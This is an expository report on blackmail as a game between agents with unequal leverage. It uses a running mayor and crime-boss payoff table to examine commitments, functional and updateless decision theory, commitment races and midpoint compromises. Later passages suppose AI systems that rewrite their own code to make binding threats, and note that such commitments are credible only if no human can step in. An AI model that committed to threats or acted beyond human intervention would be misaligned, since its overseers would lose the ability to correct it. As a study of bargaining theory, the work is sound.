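# Blackmail between agents with unequal bargaining positions

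## The blackmail game and what unequal leverage means

In game theory, blackmail is a threat, made to obtain a concession, to do something that would harm another agent and would not in itself benefit the threatener. The everyday meaning is narrower. *Blackmail / Extortion*, a glossary entry on the web forum LessWrong, which has hosted much informal work on the subject, reserves "blackmail" for threats to reveal information and uses "extortion" as the general term. Theorists mostly ignore the difference because a threat to publish a secret and a threat to burn down a shop can have the same payoffs.

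Ellsberg modeled blackmail as a game in a March 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In his small table, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. He meant it to cover deterrence between states as well as ordinary crime. He also noted that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which gives the victim a reason to doubt it.

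Lawyers divide the subject differently. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, sorts conditional threats by whether the threatened act is permissible. Threatening a permissible act is ordinarily bargaining, and threatening an impermissible one is ordinarily extortion. Blackmail is an exception because the act is permissible but the threat is not. An acquaintance may lawfully tell a wife that her husband is unfaithful, but he commits a crime if he asks the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet. Why this is a crime is a famous puzzle in criminal law, but we don't need to solve it for a game-theoretic analysis. The analysis here depends on what each agent stands to gain or lose, and what each would have done otherwise.

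### The mayor and the crime boss

A local crime boss knows a newly elected mayor's dark secrets. The boss can threaten to release them unless the mayor does him a favour, or he can leave the mayor alone. If he makes the threat, the mayor can give in or refuse. The story and its numbers come from an online discussion of pre-commitment, and this report uses the same numbers for every rule and argument it examines later.

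| What happens | Blackmailer (crime boss) | Target (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | 20 | -10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the blackmailer carries it out | -1 | -100 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. The gaps between them show which gambles the agent would accept. The mayor is indifferent between losing 10 for certain and running a one-in-ten risk of losing 100. If nothing else were at stake, he should give in whenever he thinks the chance of exposure after a refusal is above 10%. The utilities must also include later effects, so if paying the boss would attract three more blackmailers, the -10 has to account for that.

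Each agent's payoffs are on a separate scale, so the table doesn't show that the mayor would suffer a hundred times as much as the boss. That comparison needs a common unit, such as money. Payoffs within one agent's column can still be compared. The boss can win 20 for every 1 he risks, and the mayor loses ten times as much from exposure as from conceding.

The table omits the outcome in which the mayor refuses and the boss doesn't carry out his threat. The boss would probably prefer this to releasing the secrets, since by then he has lost the favour and releasing them would only lower his payoff by 1. The table excludes this outcome by assuming that the boss has made a commitment, which is a policy that an agent fixes in advance, makes visible to the other agent, and follows even when doing so leaves it worse off. The boss may commit to punishing refusal, but the mayor may also commit to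 refusing, and who wins when both try is a separate question.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably, or stake something he will lose if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. He can also appear irrational, which Ellsberg thought Hitler did by actually being irrational.

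The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the agents receive if they fail to agree. Many theories of bargaining start from that pair and divide whatever an agreement would add to it. In the mayor's case, the disagreement point is (0, 0) if failing to agree means that the two men go their separate ways, and (-1, -100) if it means that the secrets come out. Much of the dispute over blackmail is about which of these to use.

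### Trade, warnings and brinkmanship

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the payoffs of a true case of blackmail. Surrender must be the threatener's best outcome. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than either backing down or never making it. Both surrender and a carried-out threat must leave the victim worse off than the default, in which nobody threatens anything. The mayor's game meets every condition that can be checked from the table.

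Trade does not meet the last condition. Suppose a collector values a rare object at £1,000 and its owner values it at £9. The owner can say "£900 or I keep it", which is a kind of threat, but a collector who walks away is in the same position as before they spoke.

A warning differs from blackmail because the speaker would carry out the act even if he got nothing for holding back. Suppose a newspaper will buy the mayor's secrets, so that releasing them is worth 5 to the boss instead of -1. If the boss tells the mayor this, he is giving a warning. If he offers to stay silent for something worth more than 5, he is close to making a sale. The law may still treat that offer as blackmail. Berman counts a threat to sell information to the press as a type of blackmail, though the case for criminalizing it may look weaker.

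Brinkmanship has two meanings in this literature. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) use it to mean a visible action that, with some probability, causes a disaster neither side wants. They compare it to a shot over the head. In this sense, brinkmanship is a blackmail technique. For example, the boss might leak a single page with a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposing the whole file, for an expected loss of 0.01 to himself and 1 to the mayor.

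In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong uses "brinksmanship" differently, to mean a threat to wreck a deal that both sides want. He thinks it differs from extortion in what onlookers learn. An extortionist with twenty targets may be glad when one resists, because hurting that one keeps the other nineteen paying. But a negotiator who wrecks one deal in twenty frightens off the other nineteen partners. Armstrong concedes that the two kinds of threat are much the same when there are only two parties and no audience, as in the Cold War. The mayor and the boss also have no audience, unless someone adds one.

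The most useful single test is what the threatener would do if the target could not respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, applied it in the discussion beneath Armstrong (2013), *Duller blackmail definitions*. He argued that if publishing compromising letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, the blackmailer would not bother in a world where the victim simply ignored such threats. A boss facing a mayor who will never give in gets -1 from speaking out and 0 from staying quiet, so the boss stays quiet. The owner of the rare object keeps it, which does the collector no harm. The man with a newspaper buyer sells the story regardless. The test therefore separates the boss from the other two, as it should.

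The test is less reliable than it looks. A boss who had taught himself to enjoy ruining mayors would release the secrets whether or not anyone could respond, so his threat would pass as a warning. One can reply that he would never have acquired the taste if mayors did not pay, but then the test has to cover his whole history and not just his current choice. The meaning of "could not respond" is also unclear. A mayor who ignores everything and a mayor who automatically offers a small bribe are both unresponsive in a sense, but the boss would treat them quite differently.

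### Choosing a baseline

Armstrong's stories about a Baron and a Countess show how easily the definition covers cases that aren't blackmail. In one story, which is plainly blackmail, the Baron gives an acolyte a pile of love letters that would embarrass both him and the Countess, with orders to publish them unless she gives up a priceless vase. In the next, the Countess owns the left one of a pair of winged sandals, and the Baron rushes to buy the right one so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for the sandal and buys it only to influence her. She would much prefer that he didn't, since she could then buy it herself. This case has nearly all the formal features of the first, yet most people would call it sharp dealing.

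In another variant, the Baron already owns the sandal, has ordered it donated to charity, and rushes back to cancel the order. Armstrong put this to Richard Kennaway, a persistent critic, who still held that it was not blackmail, because the Countess never owned the sandal. Kennaway suggested calling it "forestalling" or "regrating", old names for market offences. He argued that the baseline is a plain fact, the state of things before the negotiation, and that a blackmailer takes that state away while a shopkeeper only adds an option to it.

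This seems right for strangers meeting once, but it works less well for parties with a past. In the Cuban missile crisis, as *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes it, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought the default was that a state may station missiles with its allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. When a firm in a declining industry wants to cut wages, the union takes the default to be the customary pay, while management takes it to be a profitable company. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2013 discussion, added that the situation may already be changing when talks open, as when a landslide is heading for one's house.

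The same post describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures. If he caught them by accident while photographing someone else, he could say he is charging for the favour of suppressing a good picture, but he could not say this if he loiters where lovers meet. The case is harder if he loiters there with no intention of blackmail, but photographers who work elsewhere go out of business and only those like him remain. Armstrong advises that settling on some default matters more than settling on exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know it. That is sensible for a society writing its laws, but it does little to help a target whose opponent rejects the default.

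Nesov doubted that a formal line exists. He had earlier suggested that "blackmail" is what a mind's decision not to cooperate feels like from the inside, rather than a property of the situation. In the 2013 discussion, he accepted a sharper version from a commenter who compared blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. On that view, calling an offer blackmail means announcing that one will reject it as unfair.

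Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, showed why the view is tempting. Compared with the carried-out threat, at (-1, -100), the mayor's concession leaves both sides better off, with the boss gaining 21 and the mayor gaining 90. If there is no threat at all, the boss gains 1 and the mayor gains 100. Blackmail then looks like any other dispute over how to divide a surplus. Cunningham thought blackmail was different because it has an obvious natural division, in which the blackmailer destroys the letters and asks for nothing, and the blackmailer greedily tries to get more than that.

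This still relies on a baseline, which is now part of the judgement of what is fair. But the arithmetic is correct, and it explains why nobody can tell blackmail from trade by the payoffs alone. That is a practical problem for Armstrong, who wanted a decision theory that resists blackmail and can still negotiate.

Suppose a trader holds the only food within reach of a starving village and asks for everything the villagers own. If he could sell the food just as well in the next town, the definition counts his offer as trade, even if the price is monstrous. He would lose nothing by refusing to sell, and his refusal would leave the villagers no worse off than if he had never come.

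Now suppose that he has no other customers and the food will rot. Walking away costs him whatever the villagers would have paid, so committing to walk away unless he gets everything is a costly act meant only to influence them. Armstrong put a case of this kind to Yudkowsky, in which a seller owns a bauble that can save a civilisation and will not sell it for less than 99.9% of the civilisation's value. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade, in which the buyer should hold out for something near a fair split. He left open whether a finished theory would treat this and blackmail as the same problem.

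If the trader created the famine by buying up every other granary, the case becomes blackmail by the definition. The villagers are worse off than if he didn't exist, and he would never have bought the granaries if the villagers had been unable to pay. The sandal story has the same structure with lower stakes. The verdict therefore depends on what the trader did before he named a price and on what else he could do with the food. That seems tolerable, though anyone applying the definition needs to know a good deal of history.

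The mayor's case doesn't have this problem. The secrets are useful to the boss only against the mayor, and the mayor's payoff would be 0 if nobody had discovered them.

### Where unequal leverage comes from

Leverage is how much worse off one agent can make the other if they reach no agreement, compared with what the first agent loses by doing so. In the table, carrying out the threat lowers the mayor's payoff by 100 and the boss's by 1. The mayor has no comparable threat. His refusal leaves the boss at -1, but only because the boss then chooses to punish him. This is one-sided leverage. If the mayor also had a file on the boss, the leverage would be two-sided, though not necessarily equal.

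Leverage depends most obviously on how much harm an agent can do and what it loses by doing it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. The essay gives three rough conditions for such a threat to work, and the two games compare as follows.

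| Condition | Alice and Bob | Boss and mayor |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener's possible gain is large against the possible loss | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| The target's possible gain from holding out is small against the possible loss | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The ratios for the boss and the mayor follow from the payoffs above, with gains and losses from holding out measured relative to conceding. The last ratio assumes a common unit. On these measures, Bob is under as much pressure to concede as the mayor, but carrying out the threat hurts the boss much less than it hurts Alice.

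Exposure to harm is separate from the power to inflict it. The boss's file is worthless against a mayor who has already confessed everything on television, and excellent investigators don't help the mayor if the boss has no reputation left to lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets should hold more of their wealth in forms that a threatener can't use, such as knowledge. More surprisingly, it suggests that there might be fewer threats in a world where everyone is somewhat vulnerable, because nobody could make them with impunity.

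Bob's position improves if he gets a button of his own. Suppose it destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (a notional figure, as he has only $10,000). The ratio of his loss to hers falls from 20 to 1 to 4.4 to 1, and she is risking $2,500 to win $1,000. The button also makes Bob's worst case worse, and it helps him only if Alice believes he would press it.

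The remaining source of leverage is the ability to commit, or to predict the other agent. Without commitment, the boss is weaker than the table suggests. Shavell and Spier showed that a blackmailer extracts nothing if he cannot commit to his threat and would lose by carrying it out, even if the two sides keep dealing with each other forever. Schwarz and Sonin build on this result, and in their model a threat that can be used only once, such as revealing a secret, has the same weakness.

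A blackmailer can still succeed if he can divide his threat into small pieces or small risks. Schwarz and Sonin find that an aggressor who can take visible steps, each with a small chance of disaster, may be able to extract everything the victim has to give. Similarly, they argue that a manager who can only fire a worker may get less effort from him than a manager who can impose small penalties.

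The effect of unequal predictive ability is harder to assess. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the upper hand. If advanced AI systems could predict people perfectly while remaining opaque to them, people could make commitments that the AI systems could verify, but not the other way around. Being easy to predict would then be an advantage, much like moving first. The essay treats the question as unsettled and finds no obvious solution even when both agents can predict each other perfectly.

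When two agents have roughly equal leverage over each other, each can offer not to carry out its threat if the other does the same, and we can at least imagine them compromising. The mayor can't make such an offer, which raises the questions of what should happen and what will happen when the target has no threat to make in return.

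## Commitments to threaten and commitments to refuse

The online discussion that the mayor's story comes from starts with a mayor who expects to be blackmailed. Hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable in this story, so before anyone threatens him, he livestreams a session in which a hypnotist makes him permanently unable to give in. This removes the row of the table in which he concedes. The boss now gets -1 if he makes the threat and 0 if he doesn't, so he leaves the mayor alone, and the mayor gets 0, his best possible payoff.

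Soon every new mayor does the same, so the boss gets hypnotized too. On election night, before the latest winner has seen a hypnotist, the boss sends him a video of the session. The boss is now committed to threatening the mayor and punishing a refusal, whether or not the mayor has been hypnotized. This rules out the row with no threat. The mayor gets -10 if he concedes and -100 if he refuses, and hypnosis would only guarantee the -100. He concedes, and the boss gets 20.

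Each man wins by deleting the row the other likes best. If both visit the hypnotist, neither knowing about the other's visit, they delete both rows and leave only (-1, -100).

Whoever commits first seems to win, but if the agents are capable enough, it may be unclear who committed first. An agent who sees that he would have done better by committing yesterday may simply act as if he had, without needing a hypnotist to bind him, and an opponent who understands him will expect this. The opponent can then act as if he had committed even earlier to ignore such commitments.

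### Five pairs of programs

One reply in that discussion leaves out the hypnotist and treats the two men as computer programs that can examine each other's code. The boss's program outputs 1 to threaten and 0 not to, and the mayor's outputs 1 to give in and 0 to refuse. The reply goes through five pairs of programs, using the payoffs from the running game.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Outputs (boss, mayor) | Payoffs (boss, mayor) |
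|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how the mayor would answer a threat. Output 1 if he would give in, otherwise 0. | Read the boss's code. If it is the program on the left, output 0. | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Output 1 regardless. | Not specified. | 1, unknown | (20, -10) or (-1, -100) |
| Output 1 regardless. | Read the boss's code. Output 0 if he threatens only when threats work, otherwise 1. | 1, 1 | (20, -10) |
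| Output 1 regardless. | Output 0 regardless. | 1, 0 | (-1, -100) |
| Run the mayor's program. Output 1 if it gives in to a threat, otherwise 0. | Run the boss's program. Output 0 if refusing would prevent the threat, otherwise 1. | None | None |

In the top row each program depends on the other, yet both finish. The mayor's program only reads the boss's code as text, recognises it and outputs 0, so the boss's program gets a definite answer. In the bottom row each program has to run the other, which then runs the first one again, so neither ever halts. The second row represents the boss's video. It has no definite outcome because the story leaves out how the mayor's program responds to the news. The two rows below it give different responses.

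The mayor who reads the boss's code before deciding refuses a boss whom refusal would deter and gives in to one whom it wouldn't. Against either boss, he does at least as well as a mayor who always refuses. However, this comparison treats the boss's program as fixed, and the boss chooses his program too.

| | Mayor always refuses | Mayor refuses only a boss whom refusal would deter |
|---|---|---|
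| Boss always threatens | (-1, -100) | (20, -10) |
| Boss threatens only if it will work | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A boss who knows he is facing the discriminating mayor will always threaten, since that gets him 20 instead of 0. A boss who knows he is facing the stubborn mayor will be cautious, since 0 is better than -1. The discriminating mayor therefore ends up with -10 and the stubborn one with 0, even though the discriminating program does at least as well as the stubborn one against any given boss.

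This small game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of programs from which neither man gains by switching alone. In the first, the boss always threatens, the mayor discriminates, and the boss wins. The boss would lose 20 by switching, and the mayor would lose 90. In the second, the boss is cautious, the mayor is stubborn, and the mayor wins. This equilibrium is less secure because the mayor loses nothing by switching, and even a tiny chance of meeting a boss who always threatens gives him a reason to switch. The boss therefore has the firmer position when these four programs are the only options, though a longer list of programs could change that.

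The reply concludes that the two commitments are logically symmetric. It argues that the meaning assigned to the 0s and 1s is arbitrary, so a proof that the target can always protect himself could be turned into a proof that the blackmailer can always win. The commitments do have the same form, but the payoffs are not arbitrary, and swapping the labels doesn't turn the mayor's loss of 100 into a loss of 1. The argument therefore rules out a proof from form alone but leaves open an argument that uses the payoffs.

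According to the reply, capable programs also wouldn't simulate each other forever, because they would notice the waste and stop. Its guess is that they would then split the difference. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) surveys some of the formal work on how programs can avoid the loop, including Critch's extension of earlier results to agents with limited computing power. Avoiding the loop doesn't determine which program gives way, however. The survey also reports that Kovarik and colleagues found that simulation that uses up resources can bring about cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

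### Policies about policies

The mayor can respond to the boss who always threatens by refusing any boss who adopted that program in order to exploit mayors who discriminate. The boss can then commit to threatening even those mayors, and so on. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the space of such conditional commitments as recursive and potentially infinite.

Banning conditional commitments would be a poor solution, because they also do a lot of good. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. No unconditional promise by one player gets both to cooperate, but mutual cooperation becomes stable if each can commit to cooperating on condition that the other does. However, according to the same paper, agents have to reveal their strategies or source code to make such commitments,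 which may be impractical.

Fixing the order in which players commit can stop the regress. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), a paper about self-executing contracts on blockchains, uses *Cⁱ(G)* to denote a game *G* with an extra opening move in which player *i* commits to a strategy. That player becomes what economists call the Stackelberg leader, who moves first while the other watches. These moves can be nested, so that in *C¹(C²(G))* player 1 commits first and can make his strategy depend on what player 2 then commits to. The paper uses this to show how a vendor could take the full value of a sale from a buyer by committing to a strategy that responds to everyone else's commitments.

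Suppose the mayor has the outermost move in the running game. He commits to refusing, whatever the boss commits to, so the boss can do no better than leave him alone, and the payoffs are (0, 0). If the boss has the outermost move, he commits to threatening and to punishing refusal, whatever the mayor commits to, and the mayor's best reply gives (20, -10). The player with the outermost move wins in both cases, but the notation doesn't determine which player has it.

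On a blockchain, the system itself may determine whose commitment comes first. Elsewhere, dates are a poor guide, because the policy that comes first in the relevant sense is the one the other side takes as given when choosing its own. Suppose the mayor announces in June that he will never pay, but the boss, who has known him for thirty years, worked this out in May and dropped his plan. The mayor's policy came first, even though he announced it after the boss had decided. Now suppose the boss bound himself in January but told nobody until July. His earlier commitment does him no good against a mayor who fixed his policy in June without knowing about it.

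Being first in logical order means that the other agent takes your policy into account before he settles his own. A target can try to keep a blackmailer from being first. A commenter on the mayor's story proposed that anyone who hopes to become mayor should commit never to open a video from the crime boss, since a threat the mayor never learns of can't influence him. But the boss has to know in advance that the mayor won't watch the video. Otherwise the boss will commit to the threat anyway, and both will get the worst outcome.

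### The case for refusing after the threat arrives

So far the mayor has needed a hypnotist or a fixed program to make him refuse. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would refuse without either.

Their opponents start from causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results. Once the boss has made his threat, the mayor loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so he pays. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this as the standard academic theory and try to show that it goes wrong. In one of their cases, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a stock-trading AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay.

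An AI that follows causal decision theory pays once the virus is out, which is why the researcher releases it. But someone who used the same theory beforehand to decide what sort of AI to put in this situation would build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein take this to suggest that the agent should have been choosing something other than a single act.

They propose that the agent choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe. The agent finds the best policy for the whole situation, including the branches in which nobody threatens it, and then follows that policy. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) works this way. It is called updateless because the agent chooses its policy before updating on its observations. For the mayor, "concede if threatened" leads to -10, and "refuse if threatened" leads to 0 as long as the boss foresees it. He therefore refuses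 even after receiving the threat.

Resolving to refuse does not by itself deter blackmail. The philosopher Pruss (2015) points out that an agent who has adopted a policy of refusing may be able to drop it, and will be better off dropping it once the blackmail is under way. A blackmailer who expects this will go ahead. Nothing external binds an updateless agent to its policy, so it has to keep refusing because it still judges the policy best.

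In a harder version of the virus case, the researcher steals the AI's original code, and the AI then has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to attack. A causal decision theorist would see no point in rewriting, because the researcher is studying the old code and nothing the AI does now can affect that. On one way of setting up the case, the AI would even pay $49 million to prevent the change. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the old code, when run, faces the same choice about rewriting and must reach the same answer. They argue that the agent should reason as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm wherever anyone runs it, including in a blackmailer's forecast. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalise this.

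Yudkowsky and Soares built their own theory around that idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) later described the theory as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main blackmail case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment.

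Their agent Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, compares two hypothetical worlds. If her decision procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and Fiona loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never starts the program. Fiona therefore refuses, and would do so even while holding the letter, though with a perfect predictor the letter never comes.

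It can come if the predictor makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona still refuses, even when she knows that she is one of the mistakes. Above an error rate of 0.1% she should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but the expected loss at that rate would be only $110, so this is presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

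The mayor's threshold is much easier to meet. Suppose the boss always threatens a mayor who would pay, and threatens a mayor who would refuse with probability *e*. A policy of paying gives the mayor -10 and a policy of refusing gives him -100*e* on average, so he should refuse whenever *e* is below 10%.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment". An agent of this kind gets the benefit of a binding promise without needing a way to bind itself, and the benefit grows with the opponent's ability to predict the agent. The mayor should therefore hope for a perceptive boss, because the mayor's policy can't influence a boss who never considers what the mayor would do.

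In all these cases, the blackmailer threatens only when she expects payment. This assumption makes the target's choice logically prior to hers. If the boss threatens regardless, *e* is 1 and, by the same formula, the mayor should pay.

Defenders of the theory can give the same answer as they would about the boss who taught himself to enjoy ruining mayors. If he had himself hypnotised because mayors pay hypnotised bosses, then mayors who refuse to pay such bosses will meet fewer of them. A commenter on a post by Armstrong summarised the resulting policy as giving in only to blackmailers who would make the threat even if they expected a refusal, and whom nobody deliberately made that way.

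Suppose that 5% of bosses are natural fanatics who threaten every mayor, and the rest threaten only when it pays. A mayor who refuses everyone gets -5 on average, and one who pays everyone gets -10. A mayor who can identify the fanatics and pays only them gets -0.5. But every other boss then has a reason to pose as a fanatic, and if they all succeed, the mayor is back at -10. Whether the mayor should make an exception for fanatics depends on how well he can investigate a blackmailer's past.

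### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks readers to suppose that a blackmailer threatens an exposure that would ruin you, and that a single payment of $1 would prevent it. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain never to face anything like this again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who don't pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

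Schwarz concedes that this is a clash of judgements that neither side can win from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who face a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Functional agents come out ahead only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime would count them. But the engineer would also need to know the agent's environment, since someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory.

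He also offers a case where he thinks functional agents plainly do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So following the theory means having children and being miserable.

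Schwarz makes a more technical complaint about the hypotheticals. Fiona has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of that kind, including contradictions, and Schwarz finds no account in the paper of how to reason from one safely. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap, which leaves the general theory unfinished. It matters less in the mayor's case, where one can compare mayors who pay with mayors who refuse.

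In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends functional decision theory in a version of the $1 case where the blackmailer errs once in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times. A near-certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one-in-a-googol risk of losing $1,000,000. One objection is that the story stipulates that the blackmail has happened. Heighn answers that the target's decision is made first in the blackmailer's head, when the blackmailer predicts it. A commenter known as dxu goes further, arguing that the person facing the demand might be the real target or only a figure in the blackmailer's forecast, and that the choice to pay or refuse settles which. Schwarz is not persuaded, writing that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

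The two sides agree on the arithmetic. If the boss wrongly threatens a refuser 1% of the time, the mayor loses 1 on average with a policy of refusing and 10 with a policy of paying. Once a threat has arrived, he loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying. The two sides disagree about which comparison determines what it is rational to do. The boss doesn't need to settle that. He cares what the mayor will do, so a policy of refusing deters him equally well whether the mayor's reasons for it are good or bad.

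Schwarz would build an agent that refuses by changing what it cares about. A proud man who would rather bring his blackmailer down with him than submit is following causal decision theory when he refuses. In the running game, the mayor would have to value defiance at more than 90 to prefer it to paying. The boss gains nothing by threatening him if he can see that pride. But if the boss can't see it, or has already committed to threatening, the proud mayor loses 100 like anyone else who refuses.

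In a later post, Schwarz separates commitment from choice. He was discussing Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a fortune in one box only if she expects you to leave a second, smaller prize behind. An agent who bound himself beforehand to leave the prize will do so, but he is then carrying out a plan rather than making a choice. On this view, it can be rational for the mayor to bind himself to refuse, and he can end up refusing, without the refusal being a rational choice. That would keep the standard theory intact, but it would also make a great deal depend on whether the mayor bound himself in time.

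### Who gets to be first

Armstrong wrote up a model of Yudkowsky's, under the name of the "blackmail equation", in which the order of reasoning decides everything. The Baron and the Countess of his other stories have had an affair, and revealing it would cost each of them 100. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The Baron has four possible tactics:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
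|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | (10, -10) |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | (0, 0) |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | (-100, -100) |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | (0, 0) |

The Baron considers each of his possible tactics, assuming that the Countess will correctly treat it as fixed and reply as well as she can. Blackmail gives him the most, so he chooses it and she pays. The harm he would suffer by carrying out the threat doesn't affect his choice, because he never has to carry it out. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace without changing the result.

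Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron can imagine different tactics and see how the Countess would respond to each, while she treats whatever he chooses as given. Two agents can't hold this position over each other. However, the Countess's brother, the Archduke, might hold it over the Baron and could protect her by threatening to shoot the Baron if he tries blackmail.

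Commenters on the post asked what stops the Countess from having decided beforehand never to pay. Nothing does, as someone conceded in a reply. The model shows only that an agent built in a certain way is open to blackmail, not that every agent is or that the Countess could not rebuild herself. If the mayor in the running game has the Baron's position instead, he compares "pay if threatened" with "refuse if threatened" and assumes that the boss will take either as fixed. He gets -10 for paying and 0 for refusing, so he refuses.

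Examining the Countess helps the Baron because he finds that she adapts to him. If he had found that she had a rule never to pay, the same insight would have made him give up. His advantage therefore doesn't show that the better-informed party wins, a conclusion that would conflict with the earlier argument that a poor predictor has the upper hand.

If each agent wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may follow among "consequentialists", his term for agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. He compares the situation to the game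 of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes each agent as learning about the other along its own timeline and yielding, at every point, to the commitments it has discovered so far. Committing "first" therefore again has little to do with clock time. Because agents yield to the commitments they discover, thinking about the opponent can be dangerous. A mayor who studies the boss for a week, for example, may discover a commitment that he would have been better off not knowing about.

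Updatelessness doesn't free an agent from the race to commit first. Kokotajlo compares adopting it to making many commitments at once. A real agent can't work out every relevant fact beforehand, so it has to choose how long to think first. Everyone would be better off if all sides learned more before committing, but each side gains by committing sooner. In his example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different rule for a fair split. When they meet years later, they go to war over the difference.

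Kokotajlo presents this as a possibility and says he isn't certain that it is a big problem. In response to the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he notes that software could commit itself far more easily than people can, by altering its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines. The ability to commit also makes honest deals easier, and a threat can itself depend on a promise, as in that report's example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can guarantee to restore the files.

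The pressure to commit early also depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Bullying early benefits an agent among consequentialists, but mostly leads to damaging fights with people who resist bullies on principle.

A commitment to threaten or to refuse works against an opponent who adapts to it, but fails against one who never learns of it or has already made the contrary commitment. Whether the boss or the mayor prevails depends on who can see the other's policy in time and on how willing each man is to risk a collision. The boss is more willing, because a collision would hurt him very little compared with what he would gain from a concession, so he can tolerate being wrong about his opponent far more often than the mayor can.

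## The midpoint compromise and what it costs the party that cannot threaten back

The guess that the boss and the mayor would split the difference comes from the reply that treats them as programs. The argument is that the commitments to threaten and to refuse are logically symmetric, and that two agents of equal ability will reason in much the same way and know this about each other. If both hold to their commitments, the boss threatens, the mayor refuses and the secrets come out, which neither wants. They therefore converge on the midpoint between what each wants.

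The reply's author offers the midpoint compromise as a guess, with much less confidence than the points about logical form. It concerns two superintelligences (agents far more capable than any human) in isolation, not people. The author also dislikes the result. A compromise might look like ordinary trade when two agents can blackmail each other, but when only one can, the midpoint seems to be that this agent makes half of its possible threats and the other gives in every time. The author sees no way around this and can only hope that the better side happens to be the stronger one.

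In the running game, the boss's favourite outcome is for the mayor to concede, at (20, -10), and the mayor's is to receive no threat, at (0, 0). The midpoint compromise is the average of the two, (10, -5). A fair coin toss would give these expected payoffs, with the boss getting his favourite outcome on heads and the mayor getting his on tails. Game theorists call this random dictatorship, because chance picks which party decides the outcome.

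### Half the threats and full compliance

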